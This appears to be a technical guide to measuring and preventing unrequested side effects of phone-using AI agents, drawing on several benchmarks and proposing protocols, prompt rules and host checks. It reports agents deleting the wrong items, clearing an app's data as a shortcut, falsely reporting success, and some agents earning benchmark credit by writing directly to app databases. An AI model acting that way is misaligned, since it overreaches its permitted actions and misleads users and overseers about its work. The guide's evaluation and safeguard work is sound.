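When testers cannot read the stored data, they usually give the screenshots to an AI model and ask whether the agent succeeded. Wu and colleagues did this for their runs on the real phone, then reviewed the verdicts by hand. The judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, was wrong about 12 of 118 runs (10.2%), passing eight that had failed and rejecting four that had succeeded. GPT-5.4 judged the same runs and also made 12 errors, some of them on runs that Qwen3.6-Plus had judged correctly.

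These 118 runs were harder to judge than a further 30, which came from tasks that the agents had almost always failed in the simulation. Qwen3.6-Plus made no mistakes on those 30. The errors occurred on runs where the agent had at least come close to completing the task, which are the runs where a tester most needs a reliable verdict.

An error rate of this size is a serious problem for measuring side effects, because side effects are rare. Suppose 5% of runs contain one, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean runs. The measured rate would be almost 10%, and nearly half of the flagged runs would be clean. In practice the judge would also miss some side effects, since a screenshot of the calendar does not show a message sent from another app.

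*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a more careful judge for agents that use websites. Before it receives any record of the run, it writes a list of criteria based on the task. It then picks out the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and uses them to score the run on that criterion. No list written in advance can cover every way a task may go wrong, so the verifier also checks the run for unrequested actions in a separate pass. In one example, the user asked the agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. None of the criteria covered this, but the separate pass caught it.

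Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with human judgments on two sets of runs. It passed 1% of the failed runs in one set and 8% in the other. WebVoyager's older judge passed 10% and 28%, even when it used the same underlying model. But the Universal Verifier also rejected about 31% of the successful runs in both sets, so a tester who relied on it would underestimate the agent's success rate. These figures measure verdicts on whole runs, not the share of unrequested actions that the side-effect pass catches.

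Human reviewers miss errors too. In one of the two sets, reviewers judged each run first without the verifier's reasoning and then with it. After reading it, they changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One reviewer admitted giving too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct. Stored data is better evidence of side effects than a verdict from either kind of judge. An automated judge is most useful for apps whose data the tester cannot reach, with a person checking every run it flags and a sample of those it passes.

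### Failed runs can leave damage too

It is tempting to look for side effects only in successful runs, since a failed run already counts against the agent. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, show why that is a mistake. They tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows desktop software, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records or setting up a payroll. After each run, a program checked the files, database entries or returned values that mattered for the task. They sorted the runs into four classes:

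- **Valid success**: the agent reports success and has done the task correctly.
- **Invalid success**: the agent reports success, but the result is wrong or something else has changed.
- **Valid failure**: the agent does not finish, but leaves the data in an acceptable state.
- **Invalid failure**: the agent does not finish and leaves unintended changes behind.

When the agents worked from instructions written by experts, 24 of the 168 runs ended in one of the two invalid classes. Nineteen were invalid successes, including one in which the agent created a patient record with the wrong insurance number and reported success. The other five were invalid failures, out of 71 failed runs, which shows that a failed run is not always harmless. With only one run per task and agent, these counts are too small to rank the agents.

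GPT-5.4 left no damage, but it completed only one of the 28 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 correctly and had three invalid successes. A tester who looked only at damage would prefer GPT-5.4.

LegacyWorld and MobileGym would treat a half-finished task differently. Suppose an agent deletes one of the two duplicate taxi expenses and then reports that it cannot continue. MobileGym's comparison would find no side effect, because the task permits that deletion. LegacyWorld typically accepts a failed run only if the data it monitors are unchanged, so it would probably call this an invalid failure. MobileGym's approach seems fairer for the expenses, since the user is one step closer to the goal, but LegacyWorld's is clearly right for a bank transfer that debits one account without crediting the other. The tester should decide for each task whether a partial result is acceptable.

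### A measuring protocol

The following protocol combines these methods for a team that wants to measure its own phone agent.

1. **Add look-alike items to every task.** For the taxi task, these could include a ride with the same amount on another date, a ride on the same date with another amount, and an entry directly below the duplicates that moves up when the agent deletes one. At least one look-alike should be in a different app.
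2. **Declare the permitted changes before the first run.** A developer who writes them afterwards may be tempted to excuse what the agent did. Test the rules on a correct run, a half-finished run and a run with a deliberate extra deletion.
3. **Restore the whole phone before each run.** Otherwise a change that the agent made in one app can affect a later task. Wu and colleagues note that AndroidWorld's saved copies of app files do not capture account data or data on a server.
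4. **Run each task several times with different values.** Keep the model version, the step budget and the host's rules the same throughout.
5. **Save the data after every action.** This also captures the shorter late stops that Overdue Termination leaves out.
6. **Report a separate rate for each error.** Give overreach, false completions, other early stops and late stops as shares of all runs, next to the success rate. Add false completions as a share of all declarations of success, and late stops as a share of runs that reached the goal.

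Changing the values in a task can change how hard it is. Rawles and colleagues ran their agent on AndroidWorld with three sets of random values, and its success rates were 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. When asked to add an expense, the agent succeeded if the required category was visible but failed if it had to scroll sideways to find it. Results also varied between runs with identical values. Bechard and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested agents on ten variants of each type of ServiceNow task. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent succeeded in 78.7% of runs, but it completed all ten variants for only 40.6% of the task types.

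The number of runs determines how precise a rate can be. Suppose an agent has side effects in 5% of 256 runs, or about 13 of them. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance between samples of this size, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/256) ≈ 0.0136,

or about 1.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 2.3% to 7.7%. For rates close to zero, the Wilson interval, which Rawles and colleagues use for their success rates, is more accurate. It runs from 2.9% to 8.4%. The true rate could therefore plausibly be almost three times as high at one end of the interval as at the other.

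By this standard, the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 5.5% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's 4.7% could easily be due to chance. The difference between Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, which has a rate of 14.5%, is too large to be chance.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so four runs on each of 64 tasks usually give a less precise estimate than one run on each of 256 tasks. A team needs about 900 runs with a new safeguard and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the side-effect rate from 5% to 2.5%. After 60 runs with no side effects, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

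## Work out exactly which items the request covers

As a first safeguard against overreach, the agent turns the request into a list of items, or a condition it can test on each item, before it changes anything. It then acts only on the items that qualify. In the run analysed earlier, the agent deleted the $24.00 taxi ride because it tapped the third row again after the list had moved up. If it had noted its target as "Taxi, $18.50, 3 March" instead of relying on the row's position, it could have compared that note with the page it opened and gone back.

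### Build the list before the first change

An agent can build such a list in five steps:

1. Restate the request using details the app displays, such as name, amount and date.
2. Read through the app's whole list without changing anything.
3. Mark each candidate as in or out, and note the detail that decided it.
4. Settle any doubts, from the phone if possible and otherwise by asking the user.
5. Fix the list, then start making changes.

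For the taxi request, the agent would mark two of the $18.50 entries as covered and note that the $24.00 ride is not covered because its amount and date differ.

The last step matters because a change can affect which items meet the condition. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone-agent benchmark with 201 tasks in 20 apps. In one task, the agent had to rename the files whose names began with "bid_" to "bid_" plus a number, in order of creation date. It renamed several correctly, then lost track of which ones it had done and began renaming them again. The new names still began with "bid_", so only a list made at the start could have separated finished files from unfinished ones.

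A name may match several items. The agent that confused "shy_king_copy.md" with "2023_02_13_shy_king_copy.md" needed to check for the exact name, because both names contain the same words. The user's data can make the choice harder. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) compared six phone agents across different users' versions of the same apps. The share of subgoals the agents reached was 12.1 percentage points lower in parts of an app that depended on the user than in parts that did not. The agents completed 59.3% of tasks with explicit instructions but only 40.7% with implicit ones, which is a good reason to make a request explicit before acting on it.

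**Duplicates.** Entries that look identical in a list may differ in details the list doesn't show. One of the three $18.50 entries might have a photo of the receipt attached. The agent should open each copy before choosing which to delete, and keep the one with the receipt.

**"All" and "a few".** When a request says "all", the agent needs a condition that determines which items qualify, and it has to find every item that meets it. This means scrolling until no new items appear and checking whether a filter or a collapsed folder is hiding some. "A few" doesn't specify how many items or how to choose them, and the agent can't find that out by scrolling.

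On Thursday 16 October 2025, "last week" could mean 6–12 October, 5–11 October (if weeks start on Sunday), or the previous seven days. The agent should write out the first and last dates and check whether any item is included under one reading but not another. It also has to know today's date. When Kong and colleagues tested agents on a task that involved scheduling a lunch for "tomorrow", most either made up a date or failed to check the phone's clock.

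### Look-alike items in DataScope

*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DataScope, a benchmark that tests whether agents can act on every matching item and leave the others alone. It has 32 families of tasks, each with an easy, medium and hard version, for a total of 96 instances across 14 apps. About 94% of the tasks involve at least two apps.

Before each run, the software fills the apps' storage with targets, which meet the conditions in the request, and distractors, which have the same kinds of fields but don't meet those conditions. The agent has to find the entries on the screen and tell them apart. An AI model generates the entries from hand-designed templates, and its instructions for the hardest variants call for near-duplicate names and entries that fail the condition in only one field.

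Harder versions contain more entries but require the same kinds of action. The easy set averages 1.39 distractors per target, and the hard set averages 3.22. In a family about deleting the contacts of closed projects, the easy version has two targets and four distractors, while the hard one has three targets and 35 distractors. Two families that involve copying information from files into another app have no distractors at any level, so they mainly test whether the agent finishes the job.

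Programs score the final data. Liu and colleagues tested each one on deliberately altered results, including some with missing changes and some with changes to distractors, and corrected it until it gave the expected scores.

### Scope-F1 and the cost of a wrong deletion

DataScope's main measure of scope is Scope-F1. It counts data units, the smallest parts of a result that a program can check separately, such as a deleted entry or a field with a new value. For each app, it uses three counts:

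- **True positives (TP)** are required changes that the agent made correctly.
- **False positives (FP)** are changes it should not have made, including changes to distractors and wrong values.
- **False negatives (FN)** are required changes that are missing.

The score for one app is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the user wants five expenses deleted, and the agent deletes four of them and two others. That gives 4 true positives, 2 false positives and 1 false negative. Precision, the share of the agent's deletions that were right, is 4/6, or about 0.67. Recall, the share of the required deletions that the agent made, is 4/5, or 0.80. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 8/(8 + 2 + 1), or about 0.73.

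Scope-F1 is the average of these scores over every app the task involves and any other app the agent changed. If the agent in the example also sent an unrequested text message, the messaging app would score 0 and the average would fall to 0.36. A single stray change can therefore lower Scope-F1 far more if it happens in another app than in the one where the agent was working.

F1 gives a wrong change the same weight as a missing one. This is reasonable here because an agent cannot get a good score by doing nothing, and the benchmark's designers do not have to decide how much worse it is to lose a contact than to leave one undeleted. The formula also works for tasks that add or edit items, where an omission can be as serious as an extra change.

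For deletions, though, equal weighting can reward the more harmful result. Suppose one agent deletes all five requested expenses and one extra, while another deletes four of them and nothing else. The first scores 10/11, or 0.91, and the second 8/9, or 0.89. The first ranks higher, although its user may have lost a record for good and the other user only has to delete one more expense.

The penalty also shrinks as the task grows. With 36 correct deletions and one wrong one, F1 is still 0.99. Even an agent that emptied the whole list would score 2/(2 + 3.22), or 0.38, in a single-app deletion task with 3.22 distractors per target.

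A tester should therefore report the number of wrong deletions next to Scope-F1. If a single score is necessary, the tester can use F0.5, a standard variant that gives more weight to precision. This reverses the ranking of the two agents, with 0.86 for the one that deleted an extra expense and 0.95 for the one that left an expense behind.

### Keep the list in front of the model

Liu and colleagues also propose Active Task-Driving Memory (ATMem), a structured record where the agent keeps its list. It contains the conditions from the request, the fields that describe one item, and an entry for each item. Each entry is marked as remaining, finished or skipped.

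The agent first reads the relevant apps or files and fills in the record (the "harvest" phase), then acts on the items (the "execute" phase). The host adds the current record to the model's prompt at every turn, and the model returns an updated version with its next action. The conditions stay available after the agent leaves the screen where it read the items. However, ATMem does not block wrong taps. The model keeps the record itself, so it can put the wrong item on the list or tap something that isn't on it.

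Liu and colleagues tested the same agent with two kinds of memory on one task, deleting three particular expenses from a list with many look-alikes. With plain notes, the agent wrote down the three names and deleted some of the entries, then kept searching parts of the list it had already covered until it reached the 100-step limit. With ATMem, it finished in 31 steps. Both versions had a list of targets, so the improvement came from recording which items the agent had handled. This is only one task, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

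They also trained a small model, ATMem-UI, to use the method. The table compares it with MAI-UI, another phone agent of the same size, and with a system in which GPT-5.2 plans the actions and a second model locates the elements to tap. Each cell gives the results for the easy, medium and hard sets.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Scope-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a second model | 18.8%, 6.2%, 3.1% | 38.4%, 21.3%, 13.2% |
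| ATMem-UI (8B) | 6.2%, 6.2%, 3.1% | 15.7%, 9.8%, 8.2% |
| MAI-UI (8B) | 3.1%, 3.1%, 0.0% | 10.7%, 3.9%, 4.2% |

Each set has 32 tasks, so ATMem-UI completed five of the 96 tasks and MAI-UI completed two. That difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, and the two models also differ in their training. The Scope-F1 scores favour ATMem-UI more consistently, but they do not measure how often either agent changed the wrong item. Stuck loops made up 40.9% of MAI-UI's failures, so much of its low score probably comes from unfinished work.

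In a better test of the memory itself, Liu and colleagues did training runs on the same tasks with ATMem switched on and off. With it on, agents consistently earned a higher reward, which depended mainly on completing the task. So there is fair evidence that a structured list helps agents finish long tasks, but much less that it prevents wrong deletions.

### When the screen cannot settle the request

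In one of MobileWorld's tasks, the user finds 20 October too crowded and asks the agent to "please remove a few events". The agent can find every event on that day, but nothing on the phone shows which ones the user would give up. One of the events, "Meet with Sam", is part of a recurring series, so deleting the whole series by mistake could remove months of meetings. In the run Kong and colleagues illustrate, the agent asks whether to delete only that day's meeting or the whole series.

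MobileWorld originally had 45 tasks like this, and Kong and colleagues now list 44 on its leaderboard. To make each one, annotators wrote a complete request, removed an essential detail and checked that the agent could not find it on the phone. The agent has an extra action, "ask_user", which sends a question to an AI model playing the user. That model has the missing detail and declines unrelated questions.

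| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on ask-the-user tasks | Questions per ask-the-user task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 37.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% | 0.36 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 26.3% | 32.4% | 1.22 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best result on ordinary tasks but the worst of these four on tasks where it needed to ask for a missing detail. It averaged 0.36 questions per task on the latter, so it asked nothing in at least 64% of them. An agent that is good at operating a phone evidently may still not notice what it hasn't been told.

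Recent MobileWorld results for newer models often leave out the ask-the-user tasks. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 82.1% for its own agent and 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on the 117 tasks without questions. *From Interaction to Capability* (October 2026) uses the same subset. The Qwen report also introduces a test on real phones in which some requests require a question, but its score of 92.2% is for all the tasks combined.

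A more recent paper, *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that operate apps through code instead of the screen. Its 516 tasks require the agent to clear up an ambiguity, report that something is impossible or seek approval. In one example, the user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" but bought several. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 48.6%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of the tasks, and on 78.1% when it received the missing information at the start. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in getting the information from the user.

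### When a question is worth asking

MobileWorld also scores the quality of an agent's questions, because an agent that asks about everything is little help. A successful ask-the-user task scores 1 divided by the number of questions the agent asked, and a failed one scores zero. The benchmark divides the total by the number of ask-the-user tasks plus the number of other tasks in which the agent asked something. GPT-5 scored 0.40. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS scored 0.13, although it succeeded on about a third of the ask-the-user tasks.

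The formula penalises useful questions as well as unnecessary ones, so Kong and colleagues are only partly right to take the low scores as a sign of unnecessary questions. For the calendar request, an agent may need to ask both which events to remove and whether to delete a whole series. If it asks these separately, it gets at most half a point. The simulated user also doesn't get tired of questions, so the score doesn't measure how many a real person would accept.

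Whether the agent should ask the user depends on how likely its best guess is to be wrong and how hard a mistake would be to fix. Suppose a question takes 15 seconds of the user's time and the guess has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a wrong deletion takes ten minutes to repair, guessing wastes an average of 60 seconds, so the agent should ask. If the repair takes only 20 seconds, guessing wastes an average of two seconds, so the agent should go ahead without asking. When a deletion is permanent, even a small doubt can justify a question.

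An agent may not know how likely its guess is to be wrong, so a simpler, safer rule for deletions is to ask the user when two reasonable readings of the request would produce different lists. The taxi request needs no question, provided the three copies are identical, because only one pair of duplicates fits. "Delete last week's expenses" needs a question only if an expense falls on a date that only some readings include.

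The wording of the question matters too. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, tested phone agents on requests with different amounts of detail and identified four kinds of bad question:

- It asks for something the user has already said.
- It asks about a detail that the agent should decide for itself.
- It asks the user to choose without giving the options.
- It asks permission for a routine step, such as tapping a button.

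For the calendar request, the agent should first read the day's events and then ask, "Which of these should I remove: Meet with Sam, Budget review or Dentist? Meet with Sam repeats, so should I remove only this one or the whole series?" The agent should ask before choosing events because a confirmation just before the deletion cannot settle the scope if it has already chosen the wrong ones. If the user does not reply, the agent should leave all the events in place and report that it is waiting for an answer.

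## Write the prohibitions and stopping rules in the agent's instructions

The list specifies which items one request covers. The agent also needs rules for every run: what to leave alone, what to do when a tap has no effect, and how to finish. Developers put these rules in the prompt, the text that the host sends to the model along with the screen. The prompt alone cannot enforce them, because a host without its own checks performs whatever action the model returns.

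### What published prompts contain

*APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with 557 tasks in 17 simulated apps, includes the prompts used in its tests. Claude, GPT and Gemini models received a version of the prompt for M3A, Rawles and colleagues' agent. Qwen and Doubao models received their developers' own prompts.

All three prompts include instructions for ending a run, but they differ in what the agent can report. M3A's agent can report "complete" or "infeasible", and the Qwen prompt allows "success" or "failure". The Doubao prompt has a single "finished" action with a free-text message, so a tester has to read the message to learn how the run went.

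M3A's prompt also has a rule against stopping too late: "If the desired state is already achieved, you can just complete the task." *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) has a longer version, with the example of a request to turn on Wi-Fi when it is already on. The agent that kept switching Bluetooth on and off needed a rule like this.

When an action has no effect, M3A's agent should try "a simple retry" and then switch to another approach. The longer version of the instructions adds that the agent can check its history to see whether a retry has already failed.

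Other prompts put more emphasis on checking again. Rawles and colleagues' adapted SeeAct agent must examine every part of the screen at each step, because the written history may not record what earlier actions achieved. After typing, it must consider whether the text needs a confirming step such as pressing Enter. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) describes an agent that can also read and change app data through special tools. The agent's prompt has rules for confirming the final state with a tool or on the screen, and for what to do when neither can confirm it.

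Rules about items outside the request are the rarest. The M3A, SeeAct, Qwen and Doubao prompts have no general rule to leave other items alone or to correct a wrong, missed or extra selection. The tool-using agent does have a rule to protect other items, which its developers added for a safety benchmark. The agent may "proceed only if the item is unambiguous" and the title, participants or other relevant fields match the request. Otherwise it should refuse or ask for consent, among other options. Another rule is meant to preserve unrelated settings during an update.

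Some developers describe their instructions without publishing the wording. Droidrun's *Achieving 91.4% on Android World*, for example, says the team refined its prompt by trial and error. The documentation for Mobilerun, a service that runs phone agents, advises users to "write clear, specific instructions", which leaves part of the instruction-writing to them.

### When the wording causes the error

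A badly worded rule can produce the error it should prevent. The supplement to *AndroidLens*, a benchmark of long tasks in everyday apps, gives a clear example. The prompt for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o had only one action for ending a run, called "finished", and included the note "Submit the task regardless of whether it succeeds or fails."

Under this rule, an agent that deleted both duplicate taxi expenses and an agent that never managed to open the expense app leave the same last line in the log. The tester can't count false completions, because the agent never claims to have completed anything, or tell whether an agent stopped because it couldn't do the task or because it wrongly believed the task was done. AndroidLens can still score these runs, since GPT-4o judges from the screenshots which milestones the agent reached. The AndroidLens action list for recorded human runs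 does separate "success" from "failure". But if a developer copies the prompt into a product whose host displays "Task completed" after every "finished", the host will display that message even when the agent stopped because it couldn't do the task.

Separate endings for success and failure solve most of this problem, but they don't cover half-finished tasks. If the agent deletes one duplicate and then the app crashes, "complete" would be false and "infeasible" would hide the deletion. The closing message should therefore list what the agent changed, whichever ending it chooses.

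SeeAct's prompt forbids the agent to "create accounts, log in or do the final submission". This is sensible for an agent that might otherwise place an order. On a phone, though, the final submission may be tapping "save" on a new contact or "send" on a text message that the user asked for. An agent that took the rule literally would fill in everything correctly but stop before saving or sending it.

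M3A's advice to retry is risky for deletions, because in a slow app a second tap on the bin could delete the next item. M3A's prompt for summarising each step creates the opposite risk. As *MobileSafetyBench* (2024) reproduces it, the model should "be critical" of its last action, but where an action involves no screen change, "you can just assume they work as expected". That makes sense for copying text to the clipboard, which may leave no visible trace, but if the agent applies it to a tap that missed the bin, its history will include a deletion that never happened. To avoid both errors, the agent needs to check the list again before it repeats the tap or counts it as done.

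Instructions to be efficient can also conflict with caution. M3A's agent should "pick the easiest" way to complete a task, and Open-AutoGLM's model should determine "the most efficient action", according to the opening of its prompt as printed in *Deep Dive into Open-AutoGLM Workflow*. Clearing the app's data is the quickest way to delete several recipes. There is no evidence that these phrases caused the destructive shortcuts described earlier, but a prompt that encourages speed should also specify which shortcuts are forbidden.

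Inconsistent details in a prompt can also cause errors. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that users install as an app. One of its prompts gave some screen positions in pixels and others on a normalised scale, and the model copied the pixel values. The team fixed this by changing the prompt.

### A sample rule set for the taxi request

The following rules are an untested illustration. They assume that the user wants two of three identical $18.50 expenses deleted, and that the agent can ask the user a question.

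1. **"You may delete two of the three expenses marked Taxi, $18.50, 3 March. Open all three first. If only one has a receipt or note, keep that one."** This line identifies the permitted items by their details and gives the number of deletions. An instruction to "delete the duplicates" could lead the agent to remove all three.

2. **"Do not delete, edit or move anything else, in this app or any other. Never clear the app's data or use a 'delete all' command."** The first sentence covers the $24.00 ride, the lunch and everything the developer didn't think of. The second names the shortcuts that would do the most damage, so the agent doesn't have to work out that they break the first.

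3. **"Just before you tap the bin, check the amount and date on the open page. If either is different, go back."** This would have saved the $24.00 ride in the run analysed earlier. The check needs no extra action, because the details are already on the screen.

4. **"After each deletion, count the $18.50 entries dated 3 March. If the number has not changed, wait and look again before you repeat the tap."** Here the agent judges success by the number of entries left, which is better evidence than a message such as "Expense deleted". The wait guards against a slow app.

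5. **"When exactly one of these entries remains, report 'complete' and stop. Do not open or tidy anything else."** The stopping condition describes the state of the phone. "Stop after two deletions" would be worse, because an agent that deleted the wrong expense would still count to two. The second sentence guards against a late stop.

6. **"If you delete the wrong expense, use the app's undo button if there is one. Otherwise stop and tell the user exactly what you deleted."** Without this line, an agent that notices its mistake might improvise, for example by re-entering the expense from memory with the wrong category and no receipt.

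7. **"Ask the user before deleting anything if there are not exactly three copies, or if more than one has a receipt or note."** These are the cases in which rule 1 no longer determines what to delete. The rule gives specific conditions because "ask if unsure" depends on the agent noticing that it is unsure.

8. **"If you cannot finish, report 'infeasible', list every change you made and give the reason. Do not try to repair the app or change its settings."** An honest early stop leaves the user with a short job to finish. The ban on repairs addresses the run in which an agent decided that a recipe app was broken and erased all its data.

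Rules 1, 4 and 7 contain details from this request, so the agent or the host has to rewrite them for each request. The remaining five need little or no change for other deletions. If rules conflict, the prompt should give the prohibitions priority over finishing the task.

Following these rules takes extra steps. The shortest correct run needs six actions, but an agent that scrolls to the end of the list and back, opens all three copies and deletes two of them needs about 12. AndroidWorld allows 12 steps for its shorter task of deleting duplicate expenses, so a careful agent could run out after one mistake. A team that adds such checks should also raise the step budget. Otherwise, it may wrongly conclude that the rules made the agent worse.

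### The evidence for written rules

None of these works compares an agent with and without a rule against deleting extra items, so they don't show how much such a rule helps. Ying and colleagues switched off part of Coati, a checker of actions and completion claims that is separate from the prompt. Droidrun changed its prompt along with its planning, memory and text editing, and reported one score for the whole system.

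In one AndroidLens experiment, models predicted the next action in recorded human runs, first from the overall task alone and then with an extra line describing the action to take now. The score measures how well the predicted actions match the recorded ones.

| Model | Task only | With the current step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.0 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 44.8 |
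| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9 | 59.7 |

Short instructions can change what a model does, at least when they apply to the current screen. But the extra line gave the model part of the answer, so the gains are weak evidence of how well a standing prohibition would work. The gains do suggest that a rule may work better if the host repeats it when it becomes relevant, such as by adding rule 3 when the page with the bin is open.

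Some errors persist even when the prompt warns against them. M3A's prompt suggests scrolling to explore the screen, yet APPSim-Bench lists stopping too early in a list as one of three main weaknesses behind the 159 tasks that none of its 19 agents solved. One task was to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The correct total was $3,118.98, but the agents' answers clustered around lower figures such as $1,698.98 and $2,868.98, which suggests that they hadn't seen the whole cart. Not all 19 agents used M3A's prompt, and there was no comparison without the hint. Still, "consider exploring" is weak wording, and "Scroll until you reach the end of the list" would at least give the agent a condition it can check.

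Agents can obey a prohibition when it is part of the request. One AndroidWorld task asks the agent to fill in a new contact and ends with "Do NOT hit save". Another asks for a timer and adds, "Do not start the timer." Midscene, an open-source automation tool, lists a full round of results on its website, and its agent passed both tasks. In the same round, it failed two of the three tasks that involve deleting duplicate recipes while leaving one of each, though the results don't show whether it deleted too many or too few. One attempt at each task is very little evidence, but "do not hit save" is an easier rule to follow than "leave one of each", which requires the agent to compare items and keep count.

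### Why FinalRun's scores differ

A high benchmark score doesn't prove that an agent has good instructions. FinalRun, another phone agent, has an announced success rate of 97.4% on AndroidWorld. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 104 of the benchmark's 116 tasks for *AndroidFlux* and measured 68.3%. Ying and colleagues ran it on all 116 and measured 59.9%.

The two reruns used different models. Lim and colleagues ran FinalRun with Gemini Flash 3.0, and Ying and colleagues used the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. FinalRun scored 8.4 percentage points lower with Ying and colleagues. The choice of model does not explain this, because the newer model did better when Lim and colleagues tested the models on their own (58.7% against 46.2%). Much of the difference may be chance, since both FinalRun scores appear to rest on one run per task and have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

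The step budget better explains the drop from 97.4%. Ying and colleagues held every agent to AndroidWorld's official limits, about ten steps for a simple task. They note that the released versions of the rival agents plan for up to roughly 120 steps. Under the official limits, they found, most of these agents' failures came from running out of steps rather than from wrong decisions.

According to Ying and colleagues, several of the successes reported for rival agents came from controlling apps through adb and writing directly to the apps' databases. They gave no credit for tasks completed this way, because an agent installed by an ordinary user would not have that access. They don't say how many of FinalRun's own successes this affects.

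Midscene's score fell similarly, from 93.1% in its own report to 59.1% in tests by Ying and colleagues, but several conditions differed between the two. Midscene's report used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a limit of 120 planning cycles and some modified AndroidWorld checks. Ying and colleagues used a different model, the official step limits and the lowest level of reasoning that the model's interface accepted.

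The comparison within a single study is more informative. Gemini Flash 3.0 succeeded on 46.2% of Lim and colleagues' 104 tasks on its own and on 68.3% inside FinalRun. The software around a model can evidently make a large difference, but that software includes more than written rules, and the model on its own also used a different prompt.

FinalRun's advantage was less consistent after a mistake. Lim and colleagues restored the phone to the point just after an earlier agent's first error and let the new agent continue. On the larger of two sets of such cases, FinalRun recovered in 39.1% and the bare model in 39.7%. On the smaller set, which people had checked, the rates were 43.8% and 27.5%. A team should therefore test its rules from damaged starting points as well as clean ones. For the taxi request, a test could start with one duplicate and the $24.00 ride already deleted.

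None of FinalRun's three scores measures how often it made a change the user hadn't asked for. But Ying and colleagues report that 14.5% of its claims to have finished a task were false, and a developer can learn more about its stopping behaviour from that figure than from its success rate.

### Objections to relying on written rules

**Agents have difficulty applying rules after dozens of screens**, especially rules that depend on what has already happened. This happens even though the text of the rules usually stays in place. M3A's prompt template includes the guidelines at every step, and Open-AutoGLM's host keeps its prompt at the start of the conversation.

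In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of difficulty by disrupting runs on 236 Android tasks. When they forced agents into a loop of repeated screens, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 74.2% to 61.9%, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's fell from 62.7% to 36.9%, but one of the GUI-Owl models lost only 1.3 points. Gan and colleagues attribute the drops partly to poor use of the run's history. An agent needs that history to follow a rule against repeating a useless action, which is a good reason for the host to enforce a limit on loops as well.

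To reduce forgetting, Droidrun repeated its guidance on memory in several sections of the prompt and also put the stored notes in the latest message. This may help, but Droidrun reports no separate result for it, and repeating every rule would make the prompt longer and contradictions harder to spot.

The more rules a prompt has, the more likely two of them are to require different actions. For example, "finish the task" and "do not change anything you are unsure about" will eventually conflict. Ranking the rules by priority settles many of these conflicts, but the agent still has to recognise them.

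**Developers fit rules to a benchmark.** The tool-using agent received different extra rules for each of two benchmarks. One rule covers what to do when an instruction mentions going back to "the feed", which is useful in one app and almost nowhere else. A rule like this can raise a score without making the agent safer on a user's phone. Developers should test their rules on apps and requests they did not look at while writing the rules.

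Written rules add little to the cost of running an agent, anyone can read them, and a developer can change them in minutes without retraining the model. Getting them right takes longer, and Droidrun describes refining its prompt as the most intensive part of its work. Even so, a rule that prevents an occasional wrong deletion is worth including, as long as the developer doesn't treat it as a guarantee. Completion checks by the host can catch some cases where the model ignores the rule.

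To test a rule against extra deletions, a team could run the same agent with the rule and with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place. The measuring protocol and the estimate of about 900 runs per version given earlier apply here too. The team should also compare early stops and unnecessary questions, because an agent that never deletes anything would follow the rule perfectly.

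## Put a check in front of actions that cannot be undone

A written rule works only if the model follows it, but every tap passes through the host before it reaches the phone, so the host can hold back a risky action until it passes a check by a fixed rule, a second model or the user. This matters most for actions the user cannot undo from the phone, such as permanent deletions, sent messages and payments.

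### What the user can get back

Tapping a bin icon can have very different effects in different apps. A photo app may move the picture to a trash folder, where the user can still find it weeks later, while an expense app may erase the entry at once. A developer can find out which apps delete permanently by deleting a test item in each one and trying to recover it.

Many ways of undoing an action have a time limit. Some apps show an "Undo" button for a few seconds after a deletion, but if the agent is working in the background, the button may be gone before the user looks at the phone. The host should treat such a deletion as permanent. Trash folders keep items for longer, but many apps empty them after a set period, and an agent asked to free up storage may empty them itself. Emptying the trash needs its own check, even if each earlier deletion was harmless.

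A backup restores data as they were when the phone made it. If the phone last backed up at 2 a.m. and the user entered the $24.00 taxi ride at 9 a.m., the backup does not contain the ride. Restoring it may also overwrite newer data, so a user who recovers one old expense could lose everything entered since the backup. Synchronisation is no substitute for a backup, because an app that keeps a list identical on the phone and the web will delete the entry in both places.

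Testers reset an emulator or a simulated phone with snapshots, which restore only what is stored on that device. After a reset, the phone no longer shows a text message the agent sent, but the recipient still has it. The bank and the shop likewise still have their records of a payment.

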